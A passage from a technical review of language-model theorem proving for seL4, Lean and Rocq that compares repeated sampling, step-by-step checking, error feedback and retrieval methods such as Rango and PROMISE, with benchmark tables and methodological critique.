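| P2 (two to six lines) | 100 | 2 (2%) | 5 (5%) | 11% |
| P3 (seven to twenty lines) | 23 | 2 (8.7%) | 3 (13%) | 42% |

If every theorem had the same chance of being proved, thirty attempts would leave about 12% unproved, because five attempts leave 70% and thirty attempts are six batches of five (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). Thirty attempts actually left 60%. The results fit much better if some theorems are within the model's reach and others are not. If 40 of 100 theorems each had about a 24% chance of being proved per attempt and the other 60 had none, five attempts would prove about 30 theorems and thirty would prove about 40. The real chances vary more than that, since a single attempt with the randomness turned off had already proved 22 theorems, while this two-group split would give about 10 per attempt.

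More attempts add little because, for most of the P1 theorems, this model has almost no chance of finding a proof with this prompt. Ahn and colleagues attribute the small gains to the unchanging prompt, but that only partly explains them. An unchanging prompt keeps p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, fixed for each theorem. If p were 0.07 for every P1 theorem, thirty attempts would still prove nearly nine in ten.

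Most of the evidence comes from the P1 result. The P2 prediction is based on two successes, too few to estimate a rate with confidence, and the improvement on P3 is a single theorem. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is also a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might have a reasonable chance of proving many more theorems. Ahn and colleagues had to rebuild Selene from its description because the original code isn't public, though they report that their version with GPT-4.1 follows the original trends.

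The PROMISE paper uses this comparison to justify giving Selene only five attempts in its main results, while PROMISE makes about thirty model calls per lemma. The extra attempts narrow the gap between Selene and PROMISE but don't close it. PROMISE, which searches step by step, proved 77, 36 and 7 theorems at the three levels with the same model.

AutoReal's success rate also levels off with more attempts, even though its prompts contained the right facts. It proved 96 more of its 660 theorems with 256 attempts per theorem than with five. The gain is worthwhile, but if every theorem had the same chance of being proved on each attempt, 256 attempts would have proved nearly all of them.

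### How errors compound with length

Longer proofs tend to have a smaller p because a single-shot proof has to get every step right. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the model has a 0.5 chance of getting each one right. One attempt then succeeds with probability 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 0.5%.

Suppose the model writes one step at a time, with up to five tries at each, and the checker confirms the right step before the model moves on. Each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97, so all ten succeed with probability (1 − 0.5⁵)¹⁰, or about 73%. This takes at most fifty steps, the same as five whole-proof attempts, but whole-proof sampling would need about 1,330 attempts to reach 73%.

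| Steps in the proof | Five whole-proof attempts | Up to five tries at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 2 | 76% | 94% |
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 73% |

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the checker can recognise the right one. Real proofs break both assumptions.

A proof assistant checks whether a tactic runs, but not whether it brings the proof closer to completion. One of the failed scripts for cap_swap_valid_objs ran without an error until `done`, so a step-by-step method would have recorded three successful steps. In *RAIN*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) name this as a weakness of tactic-by-tactic proving, along with errors that build up and search scores that favour short paths. They cite the step-by-step prover that He and colleagues built for seL4, which proved about 77% of theorems overall but only about 20% of the 393 whose human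 proofs are longer than ten lines.

The steps also aren't independent. If one step needs a lemma that the model is unlikely to produce, all five tries at that step will probably fail, and checking the other nine steps won't help. Dependence can help whole-proof attempts too, because a model that has learned a proof pattern may get all ten steps right together. If it got every step right for half the theorems and every step wrong for the others, its average chance per step would still be 0.5, but a single whole-proof attempt would succeed half the time instead of once in 1,024. Many theorems also have several valid proofs, so a step that differs from the human author's may still lead to a proof.

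The calculation therefore explains why intermediate checking can help a great deal on long proofs, but it doesn't predict how much checking will help on seL4.

### Where sampling did scale

Repeated sampling suits formal proof better than most tasks because a proof assistant rejects wrong attempts, so one correct attempt among thousands is enough. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on maths word problems, which have no such checker. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when they had to choose one answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the largest improvement over that range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

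Some of the best results come from competition mathematics in Lean. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes an open model that writes each proof from scratch. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 university competition problems, it solved 48 with 32 attempts per problem, 59 with 64, 88 with 1,024 and 93 with 2,048. Solving 93 was the best result for an open model at the time, although the closed system Seed Prover had already solved 331. On miniF2F, where most problems are easier, the model had little room to improve. It solved 89.8% with 32 attempts, 92.6% with 1,024 and 93.0% with 2,048.

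These problems depend mainly on Lean's standard mathematical library, which models see a lot of in training. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (Liu, Yu and He, 2026) offers the closest comparison with seL4, because it tests theorems from seven real Lean projects. The prompt included the part of the file before each theorem, with its definitions and lemmas. DeepSeek-Prover-v2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, proved an average of 46.7% of the theorems with 16 attempts and 51.7% with 32. If every attempt at every theorem had the same chance of success, 32 attempts would have proved about 72%. On Carleson, one of the seven projects, the success rate levelled off at 50% after about 16 calls, even with attempts pooled from two models.

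Sampling more attempts still helps on project-level proofs, but the gains level off early. Checking also takes time. At Selene's average speeds, thirty attempts at one seL4 lemma take 18 to 25 minutes to check, unless several checks run at once.

### Changing the odds between attempts

A different prompt can change p itself, and the usual change is to add the error message from the last attempt. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Selene by giving GPT-4 a second try after each failure. One version of the second prompt included Isabelle's error message, and the other contained only an instruction to try again.

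| Level | Lemmas | First try only | Told to try again | Shown the error message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 139 | 58 | 69 | 74 |
| P2 | 104 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| P3 | 59 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (declarative) | 38 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

On the one-line lemmas, most of the gain came from the second attempt itself. The error message helped a little more at P2 and on the declarative lemmas, but it didn't help with the longest procedural proofs. These results come from only one round of feedback with a 2023 model.

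Later experiments gave mixed results on how much feedback helps. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of small Lean programs, found that revising proofs with the checker's errors reliably beat independent attempts at equal budgets of up to 64 model calls. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 independent attempts with up to 32 rounds of feedback for 14 models. Feedback raised the average success rate by 7.7 percentage points on miniF2F but lowered it by 1.4 on miniCTX, whose theorems depend on definitions and lemmas introduced just before them. The miniCTX results varied widely between models, with Claude Opus 4.7 rising from 64% to 86% and Gemini 3 Flash falling by 24 points. Some of these differences may be chance, because each test set had only 50 problems and the team ran the feedback version once.

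Klingner and colleagues suspect that smaller models lose track of earlier errors as the prompts get longer. Model strength also mattered in *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to write and verify 77 classic algorithms. In Dafny, a language whose automatic provers do much of the proof work, Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its success rate over 15 rounds of repair. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, stopped improving early, and for open models, repair did no better than fresh attempts with the same budget.

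A revision can also keep a bad idea from the proof it revises. Liu and colleagues took ten failed proofs of the same theorem and tried to repair each one five times. Some of these proofs nearly always led to a correct one within a few rounds, while others rarely did, even after 32 rounds. Their system therefore draws first attempts from two models and uses a third call to judge which looks more promising. It accepts a revision only if the judge rates it above the current proof, and starts over when revisions stop helping. Even on theorems it eventually proved, it rejected about half of the revisions. With a limit of 32 calls, it scored 12.8 percentage points above the average of the two models sampling alone, and used 21.9% fewer calls.

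An agent can also save money by recognizing when to stop retrying. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) describes an agent that uses its failed attempts to estimate whether another try is worth the cost. If it isn't, the agent drops its current approach and breaks the problem down differently. On part of PutnamBench, this method matched the accuracy of a fixed budget at 28.9% lower cost.

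## Choosing lemmas and examples by textual similarity

Retrieval adds the project's lemmas and proofs to the prompt before the first attempt, so the model doesn't need to have learned them in training. Ahn and colleagues rely on retrieval in their own system, PROMISE, but they object to judging relevance by shared words and propose comparing the structure of goals instead.

### How a retriever scores a match

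A retriever searches an index of the project's lemma statements, which the model can cite, and whole proofs, which it can imitate. The index can also hold individual proof states, each linked to the proof it came from. The search should cover only what a person could use at that point in the project. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) describes a retriever that considers only lemmas and definitions from imported files or from earlier in the same file.

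The retriever scores every item against a query, usually the theorem's statement or the current proof state, and puts the highest-scoring items in the prompt. TF-IDF, one of the oldest scoring methods, scores a shared rare word higher than a shared common one. If n of the N items in the index contain a word, its weight in an item is log(N/n) multiplied by the number of times it occurs there. In proof search, the "words" are usually identifiers, such as the names of functions and predicates.

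The running example, cap_swap_valid_objs, shows how this can go wrong. In a hypothetical index of 10,000 lemmas, valid_objs, valid_cap and set_cap each occur in 1,000 lemmas, tcb_cap_valid in 100, and cap_swap in 10. With base-10 logarithms, the first three names have weight 1, tcb_cap_valid has weight 2 and cap_swap has weight 3. One candidate is set_cap_valid_objs, which the human proof needs. The other is an invented lemma stating that a swap preserves a different invariant under the same conditions on the two capabilities. The scores below count each shared identifier once.

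| Candidate | Score for the goal as stated | Score after unfolding cap_swap |
|---|---|---|
| set_cap_valid_objs | valid_objs, valid_cap, tcb_cap_valid: 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | the same three and set_cap: 5 |
| Invented lemma about cap_swap | valid_cap, tcb_cap_valid, cap_swap: 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | valid_cap, tcb_cap_valid: 3 |

At first the invented lemma ranks highest because it contains the rare name cap_swap, although it is useless as a premise. After the first tactic replaces cap_swap with its definition, the goal contains set_cap, and the right lemma ranks highest. A retriever that searches only once, using the theorem's statement, never ranks lemmas against this new goal.

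The invented lemma might still be a good example to imitate, because its proof would probably unfold cap_swap and then run wp, as the target's does. The same ranking can therefore be useful for choosing examples even when it is wrong for choosing premises.

BM25, a refinement of TF-IDF, limits the credit for repeated words and for long items. It multiplies each word's weight by

f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + bL))

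where f is the number of times the word occurs in the item, L is the item's length divided by the average length, and k and b are constants. With the common settings k = 1.2 and b = 0.75, one occurrence in an item of average length multiplies the weight by 1, two multiply it by about 1.4, and no number of occurrences can multiply it by more than 2.2. In an item twice as long as the average, one occurrence multiplies it by only about 0.7.

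Embeddings can match texts that share no words. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and the similarity score for two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). Which texts score as similar depends on how the encoder was trained. *PriorProof* (2026), which measures how novel a proof's technique is, trains its encoder to place theorems with related dependencies close together and to push apart "false friends", statements that look alike but are largely unrelated. An encoder trained this way takes only text as input, but its scores partly reflect how theorems depend on one another.

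### Rango searches again at every step

Ahn and colleagues use Rango, a prover for Rocq (Thompson, Fisher and colleagues, 2024), to represent keyword retrieval. Rango writes one tactic at a time and searches the project again before each one, rather than searching only once on the theorem's statement.

Rango looks for earlier proofs by comparing the current proof state s with every state in each of them, using BM25 over identifiers. A proof's score is that of its best-matching state:

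relevance(P) = max similarity(s, sᵢ), over all states sᵢ in P

Rango can therefore pick a proof because one state in the middle resembles the current one, even if the two theorems look nothing alike. It also retrieves lemmas, scoring their statements with TF-IDF. Both searches cover only earlier material in the current file and the project files it depends on. The prompt has room for 1,024 tokens of proofs and 512 of lemmas, along with the theorem, the script so far and the proof state. The model, a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, was fine-tuned on prompts in this form. Rocq runs each tactic the model writes. After an error, Rango restarts the proof from the beginning, repeating this until it finds a proof or ten minutes have passed.

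Thompson and colleagues illustrate this with memval_inject_compose, a lemma from the CompCert compiler. It states that if one mapping relates v1 to v2 and another relates v2 to v3, then the combined mapping relates v1 to v3, where the v's are pieces of memory contents. Rango first retrieved the proof of val_inject_compose, the corresponding lemma for ordinary values. That proof wouldn't work unchanged, but the model borrowed its opening, which breaks down the two assumptions. Later, Rango retrieved the statement of val_inject_compose and another proof about memory contents, which ends by applying its own lemma's counterpart for values. Using both, the model finished by applying val_inject_compose.

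Rango proved 3,325 (32.0%) of 10,396 theorems from 12 Rocq projects. More than half of the theorems came from CompCert. Tactician, an earlier tool that reuses tactics from similar proof states, proved 24.8%. Thompson and colleagues also retrained Rango without one or both kinds of retrieval and tested each version on 500 of the theorems.

| Version | Theorems proved out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 150 (30.0%) |
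| Without retrieved lemmas | 145 (29.0%) |
| Without retrieved proofs | 102 (20.4%) |
| Without either | 93 (18.6%) |

Keyword retrieval clearly helped, and nearly all the benefit came from the proofs. One likely reason is that a proof contains the names of useful lemmas as well as a pattern to follow.

Retrieval also replaced some of what the model would otherwise have to learn in training. In another test on 500 theorems, training on other files from the same projects raised the success rate of the version without retrieval from 17.8% to 25.4%. The full system reached 32.0% without that training.

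TF-IDF did almost as well as BM25 for choosing proofs, at 31.7%, but embeddings from CodeBERT, a general encoder for program code, reached only 22.0%. Neural embeddings are therefore not necessarily better than word counts for measuring similarity.

Thompson and colleagues also tried a version without scoring, which gave the model the lines just before the theorem in the same file. It proved 31.3% of the theorems, only 66 fewer than the full system. Most of the benefit of retrieval on these projects therefore seems to come from showing the model some nearby proofs, and choosing carefully among all the project's proofs adds little on average. The choice matters when the useful material is further away. For a CompCert theorem about swapping the sides of a comparison, Rango found the lemma it needed in a different file, and nothing earlier in the theorem's file used that lemma. Alternating between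 the full system and the version without scoring proved 33.5% of the theorems.

Large projects probably have more of these distant dependencies. Rango and two earlier Rocq tools, Tactician and Proverbot9001, all did worse in files that depend on a hundred or more others, although the length of the human proof predicted failure better than the number of dependencies did.

### What each system found for akernel_invs

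Ahn and colleagues illustrate the weakness of keyword retrieval with akernel_invs, a lemma about the top-level function of seL4's abstract specification. Sewell, in *Dividing Big-Step*, outlines that function, call_kernel. It handles an event, such as a system call or an interrupt, then runs the scheduler and activates a thread. The lemma is another Hoare triple:

{ invs ∧ (e ≠ Interrupt → ct_running) }
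call_kernel e
{ invs ∧ (ct_running ∨ ct_idle) }

Here invs combines the invariants of the abstract specification. The precondition also requires the current thread to be running unless the event e is an interrupt. Afterwards the invariants still hold and the current thread is either running or idle.

The human proof unfolds call_kernel and then applies wpsimp (a combination of wp and simp) with two named facts, activate_invs and active_from_running. It doesn't split into cases by kind of event, presumably because wp can find a tagged lemma that covers every kind.

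Ahn and colleagues rebuilt Rango for Isabelle, and their version retrieved a lemma that shares many words with akernel_invs but has a very different proof. That proof starts by splitting e into cases and continues with a complicated mixture of wp, simp and wpc, a tactic for case distinctions inside a program. The model kept writing malformed versions of this pattern until it ran out of attempts. Yang, Huang and colleagues found in *Retrieval-Augmented Language Models are Mimetic Theorem Provers* that models imitate the techniques in retrieved proofs when writing proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Imitation helps when the example suits the problem, but here it apparently led the model to copy a case split that the proof of akernel_invs didn't need.

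PROMISE retrieved akernel_invs_det_ext, whose proof unfolds call_kernel and uses the same two facts. The model adapted it successfully.

But akernel_invs_det_ext is almost the same lemma. Its statement differs only in one type, which selects the deterministic version of the specification, and its proof is identical. A search by shared words would almost certainly have ranked it first too, if it had been in the index.

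Rango's index probably didn't include akernel_invs_det_ext, the near-duplicate of the target lemma akernel_invs. Rango's published method searches only earlier material, and in an older copy of the seL4 source, General Dynamics C4 Systems' *AInvs* (2014), akernel_invs_det_ext comes immediately after akernel_invs. PROMISE excludes the target lemma by name but can retrieve its near-duplicate from later in the file. The example may therefore show only that the two systems searched different collections of proofs.

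Anyone proving akernel_invs for the first time would not have had the later proof to copy. The sample prompt that Ahn and colleagues print for this lemma also lists kernel_entry_invs as a fact the model may use. In the older source file, the proof of kernel_entry_invs relies on akernel_invs. Isabelle wouldn't accept a circular proof, but the prompt suggests that PROMISE's search for names also included lemmas that come after the target.

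### How PROMISE chooses its examples

PROMISE builds its index by replaying existing seL4 proofs one line at a time. At each point it saves the current goal and the remaining commands in the human-written proof. This produced 72,749 entries. PROMISE then uses Isabelle's parser to break each goal into its logical parts and computes an embedding of the result. Goals with the same structure can therefore match even when they concern different functions.

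During a proof, PROMISE parses the current goal in the same way and looks for similar ones in the index. It scores each candidate with

s_struct = (1 − d) + α·min(m, c_max) + β·ℓ

where d is the distance between the two embeddings, m is the number of defined names that the goals share, and ℓ measures how much their wording overlaps. The limit c_max stops a long list of shared names from dominating the score, and α and β set the weights.

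PROMISE takes the 30 best candidates and ranks them again with

s_rerank = 0.55 s_struct + 0.35 s_goal + 0.10 s_const

Here s_goal compares the current goal with the goal at the start of the candidate's proof, and s_const measures the overlap in names and other distinctive symbols. Ahn and colleagues give an example from their search for a proof of lookup_cap_and_slot_valid_fault:

| Candidate | s_struct | s_goal | s_const | s_rerank | Change in rank |
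|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not_empty_lc | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 3rd to 14th |
| get_ipc_buffer_words | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 8th to 3rd |

For get_ipc_buffer_words, the calculation is 0.55 × 0.34 + 0.35 × 0.82 + 0.10 × 0.09 ≈ 0.48. PROMISE keeps the top eight, so the second ranking removed not_empty_lc, which had a high structural score but little to do with the target.

PROMISE's retrieval is better described as a mixture of structural and textual similarity than as purely structural. Its structural score already includes shared names and wording, and it still needed a correction for relevance.

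PROMISE removes the lemma names from the retrieved proofs and shows the model the remaining pattern, for example "simplify, then call wpsimp with some lemma about weakest preconditions". The prompt contains up to five of these templates.

PROMISE finds lemma names through a separate search. It guesses names from the identifiers in the goal, looks for similar names and lemma texts in the repository, and runs Isabelle's own theorem search. It also adds "_def" to names in the goal and checks in Isabelle whether the resulting definitions exist, which would catch errors like GPT-4's use of internal_state_if_def on Selene. The prompt groups the names by use, such as definitions, simplification facts and lemmas for wp.

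The model then proposes several short next steps. PROMISE discards malformed steps and steps that use names outside the approved list, though it sometimes replaces a bad name with a valid one instead. If the model's suggestions are poor, PROMISE builds some of its own by inserting approved names into standard tactic patterns. Isabelle runs the remaining candidates.

PROMISE keeps several partial proofs going at once, a method called beam search. It starts with a limit of six and normally explores proofs up to ten steps deep. It ranks the partial proofs by

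s_beam = −k + 0.25Δ − 0.01L + b

where k is the number of goals left, Δ is the number the last step removed, L is the length of the script, and b is a small bonus for using a less common tactic. Suppose a state has three goals and two candidate steps would each bring the script to four commands. Without the bonus, a step that leaves one goal scores −1 + 0.5 − 0.04 = −0.54, and a step that leaves all three scores −3.04. PROMISE accepts a finished proof only after Isabelle has checked the whole theory.

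### Results on 223 seL4 theorems

Ahn and colleagues compared PROMISE with their own versions of Selene and Rango on 223 theorems from five parts of the seL4 project, including its general libraries, invariants and security proofs. The levels are again Selene's, and the researchers tested P3 only with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

| Model and level | Selene, 1 attempt | Selene, up to 5 attempts | Rango | PROMISE |
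|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, P1 (100 theorems) | 22 | 30 | 57 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, P2 (100) | 2 | 2 | 21 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, P3 (23) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, P1 (100) | 34 | 42 | 35 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, P2 (100) | 9 | 14 | 14 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1, P1 (100) | 46 | 54 | 47 | 69 |
| GPT-4.1, P2 (100) | 15 | 23 | 35 | 33 |

PROMISE did best in six of the seven settings. Across all seven, it proved 55.7% of the theorems, compared with 34.0% for Rango and 26.8% for Selene with five attempts. It lost to Rango only with GPT-4.1 on P2, by 33 to 35, a difference that could easily be chance.

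More strangely, PROMISE did worse with GPT-4.1 than with GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model. The gap on P1 was 16 theorems, which is harder to attribute to chance. PROMISE also did better with the small Qwen model than with GPT-4.1 at both levels. With Selene's method, the three models ranked in the expected order, with GPT-4.1 first.

Ahn and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 lost to Rango because PROMISE's detailed prompt was too restrictive. GPT-4.1 is good at following instructions, so it may have stuck to the prescribed patterns when its own approach would have worked better. This could also explain why it did poorly against GPT-3.5-Turbo, but they didn't test the explanation, for instance by giving GPT-4.1 a looser prompt.

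The PROMISE paper also presents the similar scores across models as a strength, since PROMISE doesn't depend on a particular model. The scores may be similar because PROMISE finds the names, supplies the patterns, repairs bad candidates and sometimes writes candidates itself, which leaves less for a better model to improve. If so, PROMISE would be useful for people who have to run a small model on their own hardware, but these results would be a poor guide to what the much stronger models of 2026 could do with the same help.

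### Does structural retrieval explain the gain?

Ahn and colleagues credit both the structural search and the search for names, and say that step-by-step search amplifies their effect. But they didn't run an ablation, and PROMISE differs from their version of Rango in several other ways.

Error handling may matter as much as retrieval. The version of Rango compared with PROMISE had 20 tries at each theorem, with up to 24 tactics per try. In Rango's published method, a single error ends a try, so 20 errors would end the search. PROMISE makes about 30 model calls per theorem, but each call asks for several candidates (eight in the sample prompt), and PROMISE can discard most of them and continue from those that work. It also removes many bad names before Isabelle checks them and tells the model about recent failures.

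The rebuilt Rango's results look low. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it proved 35 of the one-line theorems, compared with 42 for Selene's five attempts. With GPT-4.1, it proved 47, compared with 54. Selene's prompt contained only five fixed examples, while Rango's had retrieved proofs, retrieved lemmas and the current state. In the original experiments, Rango proved 61% more theorems with retrieval than without it. Keyword retrieval may work worse on seL4, but the rebuilt version also lacked a model trained to use this kind of prompt, which was an important part of the original.

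A fairer test changes only how examples are chosen. *RocqStar* (2025) ran such a test in Rocq, with seven example theorems from the same file in every prompt and 12 attempts per theorem. One version chose examples by the proportion of words their statements shared with the target, another used an untrained encoder, and the third used an encoder trained to predict which theorems have similar proofs. The trained encoder did best overall, but all three did about equally well on the shortest theorems, because similar statements there often have similar proofs.

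This is evidence that similarity of proofs is a better guide than similarity of words. It also casts some doubt on whether retrieval is the main reason for PROMISE's lead. If the choice of examples matters least for short proofs, PROMISE should have had little advantage over Rango on P1, but with GPT-3.5-Turbo it led there by 50 theorems, its largest lead. Better names and more tolerance for errors seem more likely to explain most of that gap, although seL4's one-line proofs may differ from short proofs in Rocq.

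Research on choosing premises in Lean also supports using more than text. In *Combining Textual and Structural Information for Premise Selection in Lean*, Petrovčič, Narváez and Todorovski (2025) used a different kind of structure, the graph of which lemmas depend on which. They added it to text embeddings and beat a text-only retriever by over 25% on standard retrieval metrics.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DAPS* that text-based retrievers favour popular, basic lemmas, which a model tends to know already, over the rare ones it needs to be given. They also score each lemma separately, without accounting for whether the chosen lemmas work together. The DAPS system describes each candidate by its own text and a sample of its neighbours up to two links away in the graph. During training, it learns to rank all the premises of a proof highly as a group.

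Recall here is the share of the premises in the known proof that appear among the retriever's top 16 results. DAPS reached 78.7% recall on theorems from files it hadn't seen in training, about 11 points more than the retriever from *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*. The effect on finished proofs was smaller. On miniF2F, the premises DAPS selected raised an open Lean prover's success rate from 49.9% to 54.0% with four attempts per problem.

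Retrieval may also matter less once a strong model can search. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a Lean prover with several model-driven components and reports the effect of removing each one. With Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, removing the retriever changed the number of theorems proved by at most two, and other parts of the system often found another route to the same proof. On seL4, by contrast, He and colleagues found that adding retrieval to their tree search raised the success rate.

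An ablation testing whether structure explains PROMISE's gain would have to keep the model, beam search, name checks, filters and budget fixed and change only how examples are chosen. One version would use the current scores, another BM25 over the same 72,749 goals, and a third only the distance between parsed goals, ignoring shared words. Versions with nearby proofs from the same file, or with no examples, would show how much choosing examples helps at all. The index should exclude near-duplicates of the target and everything that comes after it in the project. If BM25 did about as well as the current scores, the gain would come from the search and the name checks. A second test would use PROMISE's examples with Rango's search, because a search like PROMISE's can succeed despite badly chosen examples. Each level would also need more than 100 theorems, since at that size a difference of five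 or ten could still be chance.

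## When the right premises are supplied

A premise helps only if the model finds it and uses it correctly. One of the scripts for cap_swap_valid_objs failed in Isabelle even though it named set_cap_valid_objs, the lemma the human proof relies on. Retrieval systems such as Rango and PROMISE try to find premises. To see the most that retrieval could achieve, researchers give the prover the premises from a known human proof.

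*Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* reports that its hammer proved only 43.0% of theorems even when it received exactly the premises used in the human proofs. A language model might make better use of the same premises because it can do things a hammer can't, such as planning a proof in stages.

### VeriSoftBench

*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 theorems from 23 open-source Lean projects, including compilers, type systems and cryptographic protocols. Each theorem depends on at least one definition from its own project. The team left out theorems that Lean's standard automation could prove alone.

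Each general-purpose model wrote eight candidate proofs per theorem. If a proof failed, the model had up to three rounds to repair it, and the prompt included Lean's error messages, the code around each error and the current proof state. These models therefore had more help than single-shot generation provides.

The team ran every model with two kinds of prompt. The curated prompt contained the definitions and lemmas from other files that the human proof used, along with the further definitions needed to understand them. The full-repository prompt contained all the project's definitions and lemma statements. Neither prompt included the lemmas' proofs.

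| Model | Curated premises | Whole repository |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (an open Lean prover, without the repair rounds) | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Even the best model failed on 59% of the theorems when given the curated premises. The extra material in the full-repository prompt raised its failure rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

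That gap understates the value of retrieval, because both prompts contained the right premises. When a repository was too long for the model, the team put the curated material in first and filled the remaining space with other declarations. The comparison therefore measures how much irrelevant material distracts a model, not what happens when a needed lemma is missing.

The extra material can also help. One target theorem concerns 32-bit numbers, and its project contains a closely parallel theorem about 64-bit numbers. The human proof doesn't use the parallel theorem, so only the full-repository prompt included it. Xin and colleagues suggest that such patterns partly offset the distraction.

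The two largest repositories are ArkLib, which verifies cryptographic proof systems, and lean-mlir, which verifies parts of compilers. On their 119 theorems, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate was 17.6% with curated premises and 10.9% with the full-repository prompt. On the other 381 theorems, it was 47.6% and 43.7%. The large projects were much harder even with curated prompts, which were only slightly longer than those for the smaller projects. Having more lemmas to search through can't explain that difference, because the team had already selected the premises. Something about the theorems or the definitions they rest on must make them harder to prove.

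Under both conditions, about 49% of Gemini's failures began with a name that Lean didn't recognise. That share was no lower than GPT-4's on Selene, where the prompt contained no project context. Supplying the right names evidently doesn't stop a model from inventing others. However, Xin and colleagues classified each failure by its first error message, so a wrong name may have hidden mistakes later in the proof.

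### What the curated prompt leaves out

The curated prompt includes lemmas from other files but none from the theorem's own file, and VeriSoftBench's project page gives an average of 5.4 same-file lemmas per task. The model could state and prove its own helper lemmas, but working out what to state is a different problem from using a supplied premise.

Xin and colleagues also compared Gemini 3 Pro with Aristotle, a specialised Lean prover from the company Harmonic. Aristotle works inside a compiled project, where hiding the earlier lemmas in a file would have meant restructuring the code, so the team prepared 100 compatible theorems and left the same-file lemma statements visible. Aristotle proved 69 and Gemini proved 65, a difference small enough to be chance. Gemini proved only 41 when the team removed those statements and ran it under the standard full-repository condition.

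A few local lemmas accounted for a difference of 24 percentage points on these theorems, about four times the gap between the two prompts in the main experiment. Perfect retrieval could therefore exceed the 41.0% in the main results, since it would also return the lemmas a few lines above the target.

Results from Rocq also suggest that the surrounding file matters. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) removed external dependencies, same-file context or both from prompts for two projects, hs-to-coq and Verdi. Most models did best with both and worst with neither. Adding same-file context had an especially strong effect on Verdi, a framework for verifying distributed systems.

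### Does dependency depth cause failure?

The theorems in VeriSoftBench depend directly on an average of 11.6 definitions and lemmas from elsewhere in their projects. Counting indirect dependencies too, the average is 37.9. PutnamBench's competition problems have no project dependencies, and the small programs in VERINA have about three. Around half of VeriSoftBench's theorems have a dependency depth of at least 5, and about a tenth are deeper than 12.

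Gemini 3 Pro did worse on deeper theorems:

| Dependency depth | Curated premises | Whole repository |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 38.0% | 32.6% |
| 4–6 | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| 7 or more | 21.1% | 15.6% |
| Reported for all 500 theorems | 41.0% | 34.8% |

These numbers can't all describe the same set of results. An overall rate is a weighted average of the rates for its parts, so it can't be higher than all of them, yet 41.0% and 34.8% are each above every other rate in their columns. The breakdown may leave out some theorems or come from a different run, but Xin and colleagues don't explain the mismatch. The downward trend is probably real, since their correlations agree with it, but the individual percentages are unreliable. The table also doesn't support their remark that the gap between the two conditions widens with depth, because the gaps are 5.4, 2.0 and 5.5 points.

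The correlations are Spearman coefficients, which compare two rankings and run from −1 to 1. With the full-repository prompt, success had a correlation of −0.356 with depth and −0.337 with the total number of transitive dependencies. With the curated prompt, both were about −0.34. Depth and count therefore predict success about equally well, so there is little reason to single out long chains. The number of direct dependencies was a weaker predictor, with a correlation below 0.19 in magnitude, and the length of the human proof fell in between, at −0.254. For Rango, proof length was a better predictor than the number of dependencies, but Thompson and colleagues counted dependencies between files, not between lemmas.

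These results don't show that depth itself makes a theorem hard to prove, because other factors could produce the correlation. Theorems that rest on many layers often come late in a project's development, when the statements are more intricate and the proofs longer. They may also depend more on same-file lemmas, which the main experiment withheld.

Part of the correlation with depth comes from differences between projects, because some projects are both deep and hard. After Xin and colleagues controlled for those differences, the correlation weakened to −0.208, which is still statistically significant but leaves most of the variation in success unexplained.

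The number of dependencies a theorem has is only loosely related to whether models can prove it. Theorems in capless-lean, which formalises a type system, average 91 transitive project dependencies, more than in any other repository, yet the best model proved 51.7% of them with curated premises. Theorems in lean-mlir average 51.3, and the best model proved 10.2% of them.

The project page's sample theorems vary in the same way. One, plainly_sep_dup, has a depth of 3 and 14 transitive dependencies, and its human proof is a single line. Another, trename_trename, is similar, with a depth of 4 and 15 dependencies, but needs a long induction over several types at once.

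A proper test would change the depth while keeping the theorem the same. Researchers could expand some layers of definitions in place, or add lemmas that let the model use a definition without unfolding it, and see whether the success rate changes. Until someone does this, depth is best treated as a sign that a theorem may be hard.

### KVerus: retrieval that mattered a great deal

In *KVERUS*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a far larger effect from supplying project knowledge. Their system, KVerus, writes proofs for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Developers annotate a function with what it requires and guarantees, and add proof hints such as assertions, loop invariants and lemma calls. Verus turns all this into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, Z3.

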